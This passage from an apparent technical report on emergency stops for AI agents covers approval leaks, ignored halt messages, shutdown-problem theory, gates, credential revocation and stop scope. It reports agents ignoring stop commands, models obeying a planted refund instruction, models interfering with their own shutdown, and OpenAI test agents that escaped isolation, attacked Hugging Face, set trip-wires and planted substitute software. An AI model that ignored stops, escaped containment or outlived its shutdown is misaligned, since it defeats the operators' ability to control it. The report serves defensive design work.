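Five frameworks can pause an action to ask for approval, and all five let parallel actions go ahead during the pause. For example, an agent might request approval to delete a customer's account while also issuing an email that tells the customer the account is gone. The framework holds the deletion but sends the email. If the operator then rejects the deletion, the customer has already received a false message.

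To find out when actions go ahead during a pause for approval, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph. Each had three to eight steps, including one approval request and up to three actions with side effects. LangGraph works in rounds and runs all the steps that are ready in a round at the same time. All 577 actions in the same round as the approval request went ahead during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later rounds did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval in the workflow.

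LangGraph pauses only at the end of the current round. The operator can't prevent the leak by answering faster, because the round is over before anyone can answer. In another demonstration, a real network request reached its destination about half a second before a scripted rejection.

#### Cancelled runs and timeouts

In all five Python frameworks, the caller could see a run as cancelled while one of its tools was still working, and the tool's side effect occurred afterwards. This result is the most relevant to emergency stops, which resemble cancellations more than approval pauses.

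As in Java, a tool on a separate thread may not respond to a cancellation, so the framework stops waiting for it and reports the run as cancelled. Python's asynchronous tools regularly hand back control while they wait, which gives the framework a chance to interrupt them. The equivalent JavaScript code in LangGraph.js can't be interrupted this way. An operator who presses "cancel" is unlikely to know which kind of tool is running.

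A "no" in the table shows only that the framework interrupted the tool before its commit point. If the tool had already sent an instruction to a bank, interrupting it would not have recalled the instruction.

The frameworks varied more in how they handled timeouts. LlamaIndex Workflows passed the test. The OpenAI Agents SDK rejects a time limit on any tool it can't interrupt, so developers discover the problem before the agent is deployed. CrewAI keeps the caller waiting past the deadline until the work is done. These differences show that framework developers can avoid falsely reporting that an action has stopped.

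Khan ranks the approval leak as the most severe failure and describes the damage from a cancellation or timeout as limited to one action in flight. That limit is per run, and the retailer has 20 workers, so a cancellation could let up to 20 refunds go through after the dashboard shows that everything has stopped.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a later study, found the same failure in a working harness. In the test, someone pressed Ctrl-C, the usual keyboard shortcut for interrupting a program, during a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and completed its side effect in all three attempts. The harness then exited with the code that normally signals success. The study recommends killing the whole group of processes that a tool has started, which ends the command but loses partial work.

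*Airlock* (2026), a study of how to contain failures among many agents, reviews the stop controls in more recent framework versions. It concludes that stopping work already under way mostly depends on the running code's cooperation, and that only killing a process forces it to end. CrewAI 1.15.28 still has no command to stop or cancel a run. A2A, a protocol for assigning tasks between agents, has a command to cancel a single task, but with the caveat that "success is not guaranteed".

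#### The comparison with Temporal

Khan also ran the same tests on Temporal, a more robust system of the kind developers arguably should use for such work. Temporal manages long-running business processes, records each completed step and can rebuild a process after a crash. This record prevented completed actions from running twice.

The other failures remained. A parallel action went ahead while the process waited for approval, though nothing in Temporal's documentation suggests that it would be held. An action that ran past its deadline still took effect after the caller had seen the timeout. A cancelled action stopped only if it sent regular "heartbeat" messages, which Temporal uses to deliver the cancellation. Otherwise, it took effect after the caller had seen the cancellation. Temporal documents both the timeout and the cancellation behaviour, so a careful developer can plan for them,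 but adopting Temporal doesn't by itself provide an emergency stop.

### How often models cause the approval leak

The approval leak occurs only if a model requests a sensitive action and another action at the same time. Khan measured how often real models do this on ten specially written tasks. GPT-4o made such simultaneous requests in 14 percent of the runs in which it requested the sensitive action, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent. DeepSeek V4-flash never did in 975 such runs.

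Khan then ran four models in LangGraph on the three tasks most likely to cause the problem, with 300 runs per model. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, a side effect happened while the agent was supposed to be waiting for approval. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these runs, Llama 3.3 70B for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and DeepSeek's model for none. This happened every time a model requested the actions together. When every side effect went through SoundGate, an external gate that Khan built, none happened during the wait for approval.

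The results were different on τ-bench, an independent benchmark of customer-service tasks for a retailer and an airline. Over 431 turns with tool calls, GPT-4o and Claude mostly looked up information in parallel and then acted one step at a time. None of their 71 batches of calls with a sensitive action also contained a harmless lookup, the combination in Khan's own tasks. GPT-4o put two or more sensitive actions in 9 of its 52 batches, which is arguably worse, but Claude never did.

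The kind of task seems to explain much of the difference. Khan also gave GPT-4o five tasks with two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying colleagues, and it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Khan chose these tasks because their actions were independent, so the result doesn't measure how common such tasks are. On τ-bench, 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks need at least two actions that change something, though not necessarily at the same time.

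An attacker can also cause the dangerous combination. Khan gave four models a support ticket containing a planted instruction to issue a refund. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside some lookups in 95 of 100 runs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in none. Across the four models, this happened in 121 runs, and in all of them the refund went through during the approval pause.

These rates are not a reliable guide to what a company will see. Khan wrote the ten tasks, selected the three for the live runs and supplied simplified tool results. GPT-4o, which leaked most often, dates from 2024 and is far behind current models. Newer models could leak less if they act more cautiously, or more if they make more parallel calls.

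The framework tests are stronger evidence because they don't depend on how a model tends to behave. However, they cover particular versions, and later releases may behave differently. Khan, the study's only author, also developed the gate it proposes as a remedy. The harness test in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* supports the cancellation result. User reports support it too, including one of a LlamaIndex workflow that ran to completion after it was cancelled. Khan found 13 public reports of related failures, but none described a parallel action taking effect during an approval pause.

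### Cancelling orders on a stock exchange

Algorithmic trading firms have a legal duty to deal with actions they have sent that have not yet committed. An exchange can accept an order to buy shares at 20 euros and hold it for hours, and the trade commits only when somebody sells at that price.

Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires an investment firm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue to which it is connected. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client behind each order. The legal database Better Regulation lists the article as applicable since 3 January 2018, with no known changes.

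The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a firm can combine switches and procedures instead of using one piece of software for all its trading systems, as long as a single decision leads to the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any subset of them. This requirement is looser than the single action in ISO 13850, since several people may have to carry out the decision.

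A non-binding supervisory briefing from ESMA (2026) says firms should consider retesting after certain changes, including changes to the kill switch's logic. It also says that a firm that buys its trading algorithms from a supplier must be able to suspend or end the trading without the supplier's consent.

A trading firm's kill function cancels only unexecuted orders, so it could not have reversed the trades behind Knight Capital's losses in 2012. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, which sets rules for trading venues and is reproduced in the handbook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, treats the cancellation of completed transactions as a separate power. The venue holds that power for when its own systems malfunction, so a firm can't rely on it to undo its own algorithm's mistakes.

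A cancellation may itself still be under way when a seller appears. If it has not yet reached the venue, the trade goes through, and the firm learns the outcome only from the venue's reply. The firm also needs a working connection and a valid credential to send the cancellation, so a stop that began by revoking every credential would leave the firm's orders at the venue and the firm unable to withdraw them itself. The venue rules let a member that is technically unable to delete its orders ask the venue to do so.

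The retailer could use the same approach if its bank agreed to hold each refund for ten minutes and cancel it on request. The emergency stop would block new refunds, then cancel the waiting ones using a separate credential that is valid only for cancellations. If someone pressed the stop five minutes after the wrong refunds began, the bank would still be holding all of the roughly 1,000 issued by then, so the stop could cancel them, which would be impossible without the holding period. Customers with a genuine claim would get their money ten minutes later, and the retailer would also have to delay its emails by ten minutes, since it can't cancel them once they are sent.

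## Priority over everything else the agent is doing

Cancelling refunds that are waiting at the bank helps only if the stop takes effect while the agent is issuing new ones. For machines, ISO requires the emergency stop to be available and working at all times, and to override all other functions and operations in every operating mode. It must do so "without impairing other protective functions", such as releasing trapped people or putting out a fire. An earlier edition, ISO (1996), protected only facilities for releasing trapped people.

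For software, the rule means that the stop must not wait for the agent. Suppose the retailer's stop command enters the agent's work queue as an ordinary message, behind 300 customer complaints. At 200 refunds a minute, the agent would issue all 300 refunds before reaching the command a minute and a half later. The stop therefore needs its own path, which must work even when the model is writing a long answer, a tool is hanging or the agent's traffic is overloading the network. "Every operating mode" also covers test runs, start-up and recovery after a crash, when developers may have switched off the usual controls.

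The stop must also leave logging, fraud checks and backups running. It can disable them by accident if they share a credential or server with the agent. If the fraud check uses the agent's key to read payments from the bank, revoking that key stops the fraud check from seeing payments during the emergency. If the log is on the agent's server, shutting down the server also stops the logging. The retailer can prevent both problems by giving each protective function its own credential and machine.

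These exceptions need limits, because the agent could cause side effects through anything that keeps running after the stop. If it can ask the backup program to restore an old version of the ledger, it can still change the ledger. The protective functions should therefore accept no requests from a stopped agent. The case is harder if the agent itself does the fraud checks, because stopping it removes a protection. The retailer then needs a simple fallback, such as holding every payment until a person has looked at it.

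### Where a stop can act

An operator can try to stop an agent at five places, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Where the stop acts | What must work for it to succeed |
|---|---|
| A message to the model | The harness delivers the message, and the model notices it and requests no further actions |
| A flag that the agent's own code checks | The harness is running properly and reaches the check before the next action |
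| A supervising process that kills the agent | The supervisor is running, has permission to kill the agent and knows all of its processes |
| A gate on side effects | The gate is working and every side effect passes through it |
| Revoked credentials | The receiving service refuses the old credential, and the agent has no other |

The ranking depends on how much of the agent has to work correctly. A message works only if both the harness and the model act on it. A flag needs only the harness to check it. Many commands to cancel a run rely on such a check, but Khan's framework tests showed that tools can finish their work after the cancellation. A supervisor can stop the agent without relying on the harness or the model, although it can miss a process it has no record of.

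Gates and revoked credentials both work without relying on anything inside the agent. Revocation is stronger because the bank enforces it, so it applies to a payment instruction however the instruction arrives. How quickly and widely revocation takes effect depends on the service. Ranking revocation above gates and gates above supervisors is only a rule of thumb, since a gate that covers half of an agent's tools is worse than a supervisor that kills every process.

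### Stops delivered as text

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent to check an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on its user's computer and accounts. Yue told it not to do anything without permission. In a post reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), Yue explains that this had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program shortens a long conversation to make room for more. The instruction to wait got lost in the process.

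The agent began deleting emails. Between 6:00 and 6:03 in the evening, Yue asked what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept going. Yue was messaging it from a phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes Yue saying that nothing worked "until I killed all the processes on the host". The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

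Both of Yue's safeguards were text. The request for approval disappeared from the conversation, and the later messages did not end the loop. It isn't clear whether the model read those messages and carried on or the harness failed to deliver them in time. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had tried to reduce the risk beforehand by searching the agent's files for instructions to "be proactive" and deleting every one she found.

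OpenClaw may have had a working stop command. 3DTested's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*, a weaker source, reports that readers told Yue it has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop". If they were right, "STOP OPENCLAW" may have failed because of the extra word. An emergency stop shouldn't depend on a person in a hurry remembering the exact wording.

#### The mid-task halt experiment

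In June 2026, *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured how often models ignore a request to stop during a harmless task. An agent logged in to a server, checked its disk space, memory, load and busiest processes, and wrote a summary. After its first or second command, it received text saying that the operation had been halted and telling any automated agent to issue no further commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator.

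In some runs, the harness added the halt to the output of the agent's last command, where a server could place such a notice. In others, the harness inserted it into the conversation as a message. An agent counted as stopped only if it issued no further commands.

| Model | Where the halt appeared | Runs in which the agent mentioned it | Runs in which the agent stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
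| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini, repeat test | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Command output | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

None of the 40 halts in the original test stopped the two OpenAI models. After a halt, the models ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was most of the remaining task. When the halt appeared in the conversation, they typically finished the work and then mentioned that they had been asked to stop, so making a stop message more visible isn't enough.

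Gemini's result shows that models sometimes obey such messages. It completed the task in all 10 runs without a halt message, so it wasn't just finishing early. But with only 20 trials, its true stopping rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent.

Munirathinam also tested whether agents turn back when a server tells them at login that it doesn't allow automated access. GPT-4o-mini turned back in all 20 runs and Gemini in 11, although GPT-4o-mini was the less obedient of the two in the middle of a task. A company therefore can't assume that a model that obeys at one moment will stop at another.

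The task limits what we can conclude, because checking disk space does no harm and a model might respond differently if its next command would delete something. The models are also well behind current ones. Ignoring commands in tool output is often desirable, since an attacker could have planted them, and a model that obeys them all is vulnerable to false stop commands.

Munirathinam then moved the stop from the model into the harness. Code called an interceptor read every tool result and ended the loop as soon as the halt text appeared, so the model got no further turn. In a simulated task with six models from four companies, the interceptor stopped all 120 runs. When the same models had to stop by themselves, they did so in 28 of 120 runs, 20 of which were Gemini's, and took 195 further actions in total. The interceptor stopped none of the 60 runs without a halt.

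The perfect score is little evidence of how the models behave, because the code automatically stops the agent when it finds the text. The score does confirm that the mechanism works with real models' tool calls, including batched calls. But the check still runs inside the agent's own program, and if a tool hangs for ten minutes, the interceptor has no result to read during that time.

#### KillBench

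A text-based stop would be most useful to people who have no access to the agent's harness. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tests such stops with KillBench, a benchmark in which a website tries to halt someone else's malicious agent by placing text on a page. It covers eight kinds of harmful task, such as collecting personal data, with 550 attack prompts. The text always appears on the second page the agent visits, so the results are upper limits. On the real web, an agent might never open the page that contains the text.

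Lee and colleagues measured how often an agent halted as soon as it encountered the text, excluding runs in which it had already refused the task on its own. They also gave GPT-5.2 a set of 250 legitimate tasks, and it completed 78.66 percent of them when the pages did not contain the text.

| Text on the page | Malicious runs halted, average | Legitimate tasks still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Wording found by an automated search (AutoGuard) | 47.1% | 22.00% |
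| Handwritten command to stop | 46.3% | 0.80% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.60% |
| String of characters optimised against another model | 3.7% | 48.39% |

On average, even the best text failed in more than half of the runs. Across all the texts, the share of runs halted ranged from 8.9 percent for Gemma 4 to 46.2 percent for GPT-5.2. AutoGuard halted 98 percent of runs in the most favourable combination of model and set-up, but only 16.4 percent when the operator had told the agent in advance to ignore such text. Lee and colleagues ran each combination once, so small differences, such as the one between the top two methods, mean little.

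Every text also disrupted legitimate agents, which is a serious drawback for a website that wants to keep its ordinary visitors. This matters less for the retailer's own emergency stop, which is supposed to halt good and bad refunds alike. The retailer's concern is the failure rate, because a stop that works half the time is too unreliable for an emergency.

The retailer also has to allow for the possibility that a model might interfere with a stop rather than just overlook it. Munirathinam, reviewing earlier research, notes that some tested models have interfered with their own shutdown.

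### Why no fixed penalty puts the stop first

Developers could try to train the model to value stopping above everything else. The obvious method is a penalty for carrying on. Suppose an agent chooses whichever action has the highest expected score. Finishing its work earns *v* points, stopping earns nothing, and carrying on after a stop command costs *M* points. The agent carries on whenever

*v* − *M* > 0, or in other words *v* > *M*.

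If an agent earns one point per refund and loses 10,000 for ignoring a stop command, it stops when 9,000 refunds are waiting but carries on when 11,000 are. A higher penalty only raises the number of refunds at which the agent ignores the command. Ordinary numbers have the Archimedean property, meaning that enough small amounts always add up to more than any given large one, so no finite penalty can outweigh every possible task.

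The retailer could cap the value of the work instead. If no backlog counts for more than 5,000 points, a penalty of 10,000 is always enough, as long as the agent is sure the command is genuine. If it thinks the chance is only 40 percent, the expected penalty falls to 4,000 points and the agent carries on. A cap helps, but whether the agent stops then depends on how likely it thinks the command is to be genuine.

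Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose to give up the Archimedean property. In their approach, the shutdown instruction has strict priority over the task. We can write each outcome as a pair (*s*, *t*), where *s* records whether the agent obeyed the instruction and *t* is the value of the task. One outcome then ranks above another under the following rule:

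(*s*₁, *t*₁) is better than (*s*₂, *t*₂) if *s*₁ > *s*₂, or if *s*₁ = *s*₂ and *t*₁ > *t*₂.

Dictionaries order words the same way. The second letter matters only when the first letters match. If one option obeys the stop and the other doesn't, *t* has no effect on the choice, however many refunds are waiting.

The value of *s* has to depend on what the person has said, because an agent that simply liked being off would try to get itself switched off, and one that disliked it would try to stay on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that makes this precise. The agent in the theorem can press a shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. They don't depend on which options are available, and the agent cares how it handles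 the button only because of the consequences. Such an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and will reliably press the button itself if it prefers what happens after a press.

Benavoli and colleagues prove a similar result for an agent that values shutdown and its task independently and adds the two values together. They propose making shutdown preferable when the person has said "shut down" and staying on preferable when the person has said the opposite. They acknowledge that this idea, though simple, would be hard for a model to learn from examples of human preferences.

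An agent can follow a rule to obey stop instructions and still avoid being stopped, by preventing anyone from giving such an instruction. *Absolutist AI* (2023) proposes two absolute duties, one to comply when someone presses the stop button and another not to interfere with anyone pressing it. The agent may still prefer that nobody presses it. The paper concedes that the agent would be motivated to look for loopholes in its duties, so developers would have to specify them precisely and train it to follow them.

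Strict priority causes a different problem when outcomes are uncertain. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) derives a ranking in which the probability of avoiding an unsafe outcome comes first, and the expected value of the task matters only between equally safe options. If missing a stop command counts as unsafe, an agent following this ranking literally would give up every refund to slightly reduce a one-in-a-million chance of missing one, and might do nothing except check the stop button. The ranking is usable only if it depends on whether a stop is in force, which is a definite fact.

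Before every action, ordinary code can check whether a stop has been issued. The check needs no training and doesn't depend on the value of the pending work.

### A gate in front of every side effect

Khan's SoundGate is a working example of such a check. Khan argues that a checkpoint of some kind is unavoidable if a framework runs actions in parallel and a pause is to hold them all. The argument assumes that two branches of the same step can produce side effects independently, and that a request for approval pauses only its own branch. When an account deletion is waiting for approval and a parallel branch is about to send an email, there are three possibilities:

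- Nothing delays the email, so it can go out before the person has decided.
- The framework's schedule delays the email, along with every other side effect in the step, until the person has decided. The actions no longer run in parallel.
- A separate component holds each side effect until it has checked whether the action may go ahead.

The same reasoning applies to an emergency stop. If the retailer lets only one worker act at a time, a stop can take effect between two refunds, but the agent issues 10 refunds a minute instead of 200. With a checkpoint, all 20 workers can run at full speed, and a stop can still block each payment.

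Running one action at a time is reasonable for an agent that makes a few important decisions a day. Khan also accepts that frameworks could build the checkpoint into their own code. An external gate has a practical advantage, though, because a company can use the same gate with several frameworks and doesn't have to wait for each framework to fix its own pauses and cancellations.

SoundGate runs as a separate program. Developers wrap each tool in about 20 lines of code that ask the gate for permission before the tool acts. The request identifies the run and the action, using an idempotency key, and states whether a person has to approve it. The gate enforces four properties:

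- It holds an action that needs approval until a person has decided.
- It never releases an action that a person has rejected, even if the agent submits it again.
- It releases each action in a run at most once.
- After somebody cancels a run, it refuses all further actions from that run and drops any that it was holding.

The gate checks for a cancellation first. If a manager approves a refund just after an operator has cancelled the run, the gate still blocks the refund. This gives the stop strict priority, which a penalty can't do. But a cancellation applies to only one run, so the retailer's button would have to cancel the runs of all 20 workers, the sub-agent and the nightly job.

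In Khan's tests, SoundGate blocked every violation that the six frameworks had shown, including side effects that a tool attempted after its run had been cancelled. Khan also ran 20 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, with the gate approving every change immediately, to see whether it interferes with legitimate work. All 20 of the agent's changes went through. The gate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each change and 3.3 milliseconds at most, while a whole task took more than half a minute. The sample is small, but the delay is so short that a larger one is unlikely to change the conclusion. For the retailer, three side effects per refund would add about 3 milliseconds to a 6-second call.

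The gate can also save each decision to disk before it responds, so that a crash doesn't erase earlier cancellations. This raises the typical delay to between 7 and 11 milliseconds, which is still short for a payment.

If a tool can't reach the gate, its wrapper has to refuse the action. Khan tested this by killing the gate mid-session, and the next action did not go ahead. A broken gate therefore stops the agent, which suits a function that must be available at all times. However, customers with genuine claims also have to wait until somebody repairs the gate.

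### Paths that miss the gate

All of these guarantees depend on what Khan calls complete mediation, meaning that every side effect passes through the gate. The natural objection is that a developer will forget the wrapper on some tool, such as one that issues store vouchers. The agent would then keep issuing vouchers after the stop, and nothing unusual would appear in the gate's log.

Khan offers a program that searches the code for unwrapped tools. It helps catch careless mistakes by finding direct calls to tools that developers have registered as having side effects. It can't guarantee that every tool is wrapped, because it can miss calls the code constructs at runtime and calls inside third-party libraries.

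The stronger reply is to have the operating system block all network traffic from the agent's tools except connections to the gate. The forgotten voucher tool then gets an error the first time it tries to act, so the developer is likely to find the mistake in testing instead of during an emergency. Khan ran the five Python frameworks under such a block. The gate worked as before, and the operating system refused connections from a tool without a wrapper.

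Blocking the network doesn't prevent side effects on the same computer. For example, a tool could still write to a shared file that another program reads and acts on. Khan therefore tested further operating-system restrictions, which blocked file writing, local connections between programs and shared memory, all of which were possible without them. The methods work only on Linux, and they rely on the agent being unable to break out through a flaw in the operating system.

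A default block is easier to apply to an agent that needs only a few known services. The refund agent needs only the ledger, the bank and the email service. A research agent may need to open any page on the web, and opening a page can have a side effect, such as confirming a subscription. The gate would have to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones, which is much harder than checking whether a refund belongs to a cancelled run.

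Khan's tests under the block used scripted side effects, so no tool had to reach a real bank. The retailer would need a separate program on the other side of the block to send the payments that the gate releases. It makes sense to store the bank key there too, so that the agent can't pay anyone directly even if it gets around the block. If the operator suspects that someone has copied the key, the stop should also revoke it at the bank.

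## Span of control: which processes, credentials and copies one stop reaches

The retailer's gate can refuse every payment from the 20 refund workers, but the designer still has to decide what else the button should stop. ISO defines the span of control as the "predetermined section of the machinery" that a particular emergency stop device controls, so the designer sets it before any emergency.

By default, each emergency stop covers the whole machine. A designer may divide the machine into several spans if stopping everything could create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. A span can be one section, an entire machine or a group of machines, and spans may overlap. When setting the boundaries, the designer considers which parts of the machine are visible, how people would recognise a danger, who is likely to be exposed to it, what hazards lie next to it and how a stop would affect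 the safety of the production process.

If there are several spans of control, people must be able to tell which button belongs to which hazard and what each one stops. ISO wants this to be clear at the button, preferably from a pictogram or the button's location. Someone standing at a metal press can usually assume that the button on the press stops the press. A button marked "Stop" on a web dashboard could end one worker, one run or every agent in the company, and its location doesn't show which. "Stop all refunds" is a better label than "Stop cluster B", since an operator in an emergency will have noticed wrong refunds and may never have heard of cluster B.

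### What counts as the whole machine

An agent has no frame or housing to mark its edge. For a stop, the most useful boundary takes in everything that could still cause a side effect on the agent's behalf if nobody intervened. The main process is only one item, and several others can outlive it:

- Sub-agents and scheduled jobs run separately from the workers, as the disputed-orders sub-agent and the nightly retry job do.
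- Messages wait in a queue, often on another server. If the operator kills the workers while 300 complaints are waiting, the next worker that anyone starts will pick them up.

- Other programs may hold credentials that the agent passed on. Suppose the agent has given a warehouse company a token for refunding damaged parcels. The warehouse can go on issuing refunds after the agent has stopped.
- Outside services finish work that they have accepted. A rented server, for example, keeps running any code that the agent uploaded to it.

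The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 set up automated "trip-wires", according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). These sent information to other agents after the agent that had set them up was no longer running. The investigators come from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI.

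OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes a more dangerous leftover. An agent got a shared server to store software the agent had chosen under the name of a trusted program. If OpenAI's systems had later created or restarted a certain kind of test machine, they could have fetched and run the substitute automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. Killing the agent would not have prevented the substitute from running, because it was already on the server.

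The retailer can still use ISO's exception. If it also has an agent that answers product questions, that agent can have a separate span, because stopping it would not prevent wrong refunds. The nightly job and the warehouse's token belong under "Stop all refunds" because both can produce refunds. A second button could stop all the retailer's agents when staff suspect a break-in but don't know where. The two spans would overlap, and an operator in doubt should be able to safely press the button with the larger span.

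### Revoking a credential

In many systems, a program has two credentials, a long-lasting secret and a temporary token. It presents the secret to an issuer, a service that grants access, and receives the token, which it attaches to each request. Full revocation takes five steps.

1. The stop function looks up every secret and token that the agent holds or has passed on.
2. The issuer cancels the secrets, so nobody can use them to obtain new tokens.
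3. The issuer marks the existing tokens as invalid.
4. The bank learns that the tokens are invalid and begins to refuse them.
5. The stop function tries an old token on a harmless request, such as reading an account balance, to confirm that the bank refuses it.

The delay depends mainly on the fourth step. Some services check the token with the issuer on every request, so the first request after the revocation fails. This adds a query to every payment, and no payments go through if the issuer is down. A bank might save time by storing each answer for five minutes, but a revoked token could then keep working for up to five minutes, long enough to issue 1,000 refunds.

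Other services accept signed tokens. A signed token contains a statement like "the holder may issue refunds until 16:45" and a digital signature that only the issuer can produce. The bank verifies the signature and checks that the token hasn't expired, without contacting the issuer. This is fast and works even when the issuer is unavailable, but the bank will keep accepting the token until it expires, even if the issuer has marked it as invalid.

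An hour is a common lifetime for such a token. If the workers renewed theirs just before the stop and all 20 kept running on a route that bypasses the gate, they could issue

200 × 60 = 12,000 more refunds,

worth 480,000 euros at 40 euros each. A single surviving worker could issue 600. On average, a stop comes halfway through a token's life, which halves both figures. If the stop skips the second step, however, the workers can simply renew their tokens, and there is no limit at all.

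A one-minute token would reduce the maximum from 12,000 refunds to 200. Each worker would have to renew its token every minute, so a failure at the issuer would soon halt the agent. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, an article in *Scientific American*, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests a similar approach for hardware, in which a data-centre chip stops working unless an authorised message arrives every minute. Permission that lapses is especially useful in an emergency because nobody has to find the program to stop it.

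For payments, checking every token with the issuer is worth the delay, since the extra query is short compared with a 6-second refund call. Signed tokens are better suited to read-only requests. But reading confidential information can also do harm, so even these tokens should expire quickly.

The issuer can also change its signing key, which invalidates every token signed with the old one once the receiving services stop accepting that key. This also cuts off other programs, but it is necessary if the agent may have obtained the key. On 19 July, OpenAI agents found a signing key that earlier activity had left in a readable part of a server's storage. They used it to make a new administrator token, which the server accepted. Revoking their existing tokens would not have helped, because they could make more.

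### From one connection to a data centre

The retailer can revoke its own credentials, but other parties control many of the other ways to stop an agent. Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sort AI kill switches into levels, from the software that lets a system act down to the hardware it runs on. Each level allows both narrow and broad actions, and has one or more "intervention owners" who are technically able to carry out a shutdown.

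The table applies this scheme to an agent like the retailer's. The network and hardware actions are CSET's examples, while the other actions and the usual owners are illustrative.

| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | End one run | Block the harness for all agents | The company that runs the agent |
| Access to the model | Suspend one customer's account | Withdraw the model from everyone | The company that provides the model |
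| Network | Block one address | Cut the connections between many addresses | A network or cloud company |
| Hardware | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a whole data centre | The data centre's operator |

A broader stop is more likely to catch copies that nobody knew about, but it also disrupts more unrelated systems. If the retailer's cloud company disconnected an entire data centre, it would stop the 20 workers along with websites, hospitals' booking systems and other programs running there. It might still miss the sub-agent if that runs in another data centre, so a broad stop at one level is a poor substitute for a stop at the right level.

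Some measures fall between stopping a single chip and a complete shutdown. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes limits on interconnects, the links between chips, among the controls a data centre could apply. Such limits could hamper work that needs many chips at once, but they would do little to stop a refund agent, which needs hardly any computing power to send a payment instruction.

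Feldgoise and colleagues expect different incidents to need different switches. A provider can deal with a malicious customer by blocking that customer's address or access to the model. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader actions by owners who have to coordinate. Before ordering any action, somebody has to know where the incident originates, which action would end it with the least disruption, who controls that action and how to reach them. They also need a way to verify that it worked. The retailer can answer most of these questions in advance, including the telephone number of the bank's night desk.

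Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agentic system at every site where it could be halted. This would provide a fallback if the first attempt failed, but also create more switches that someone could press by mistake or misuse.

Finding what to disconnect is often the hardest part of stopping an agent. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, tells Hall that a local cut-off is probably trivial to build ("You literally unplug a cable") but that a worldwide one would be almost impossible. Even a local cut-off works only if the defenders know which cable to unplug.

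### Two companies stop the same agents

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages, and more than half of these joined the attack, according to Wijk and colleagues.

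Hugging Face detected the intrusion by connecting several security alerts, which a language model had helped separate from routine ones. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then closed the flaws the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked and replaced the stolen credentials. On 13 July, it locked out the remaining agents. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, to have them removed from a customer's server they had been using as a base.

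Hugging Face could do all this without knowing the source because it controlled the credentials and machines under attack. It still didn't know which model was behind the intrusion when it published its disclosure on 16 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions by the attackers, the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Part of the evidence came from logs that Hugging Face recovered from the outside server while stopping the attack.

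The lockout probably caused only part of the drop in activity. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, had stopped simultaneously at around 01:30 on 12 July. The investigators think an unexpected external process killed them, but they don't identify it. Activity had therefore fallen considerably before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

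The lockout also cut off the agents' access but left the agents running. One of them noticed that its credential was no longer valid and told the others. Another received an error, guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. If Hugging Face had accidentally restored access, that agent might have continued. A target can protect itself this way, but it can't prevent the same agents from trying someone else's systems.

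Only OpenAI could do that, and it began a week later. On 19 July, one of its monitoring tools flagged unusual activity connected with Artifactory. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, which helped show that the companies were investigating the same incident.

OpenAI then had to stop one part after another:

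- On 20 July, its staff stopped the active ExploitGym runs, ended six groups of programs that the models had created and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had set up. They disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. They also blocked ExploitGym from running again and cut off the test environment's outgoing network traffic.
- By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack.
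- On 25 July, OpenAI ended all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it.
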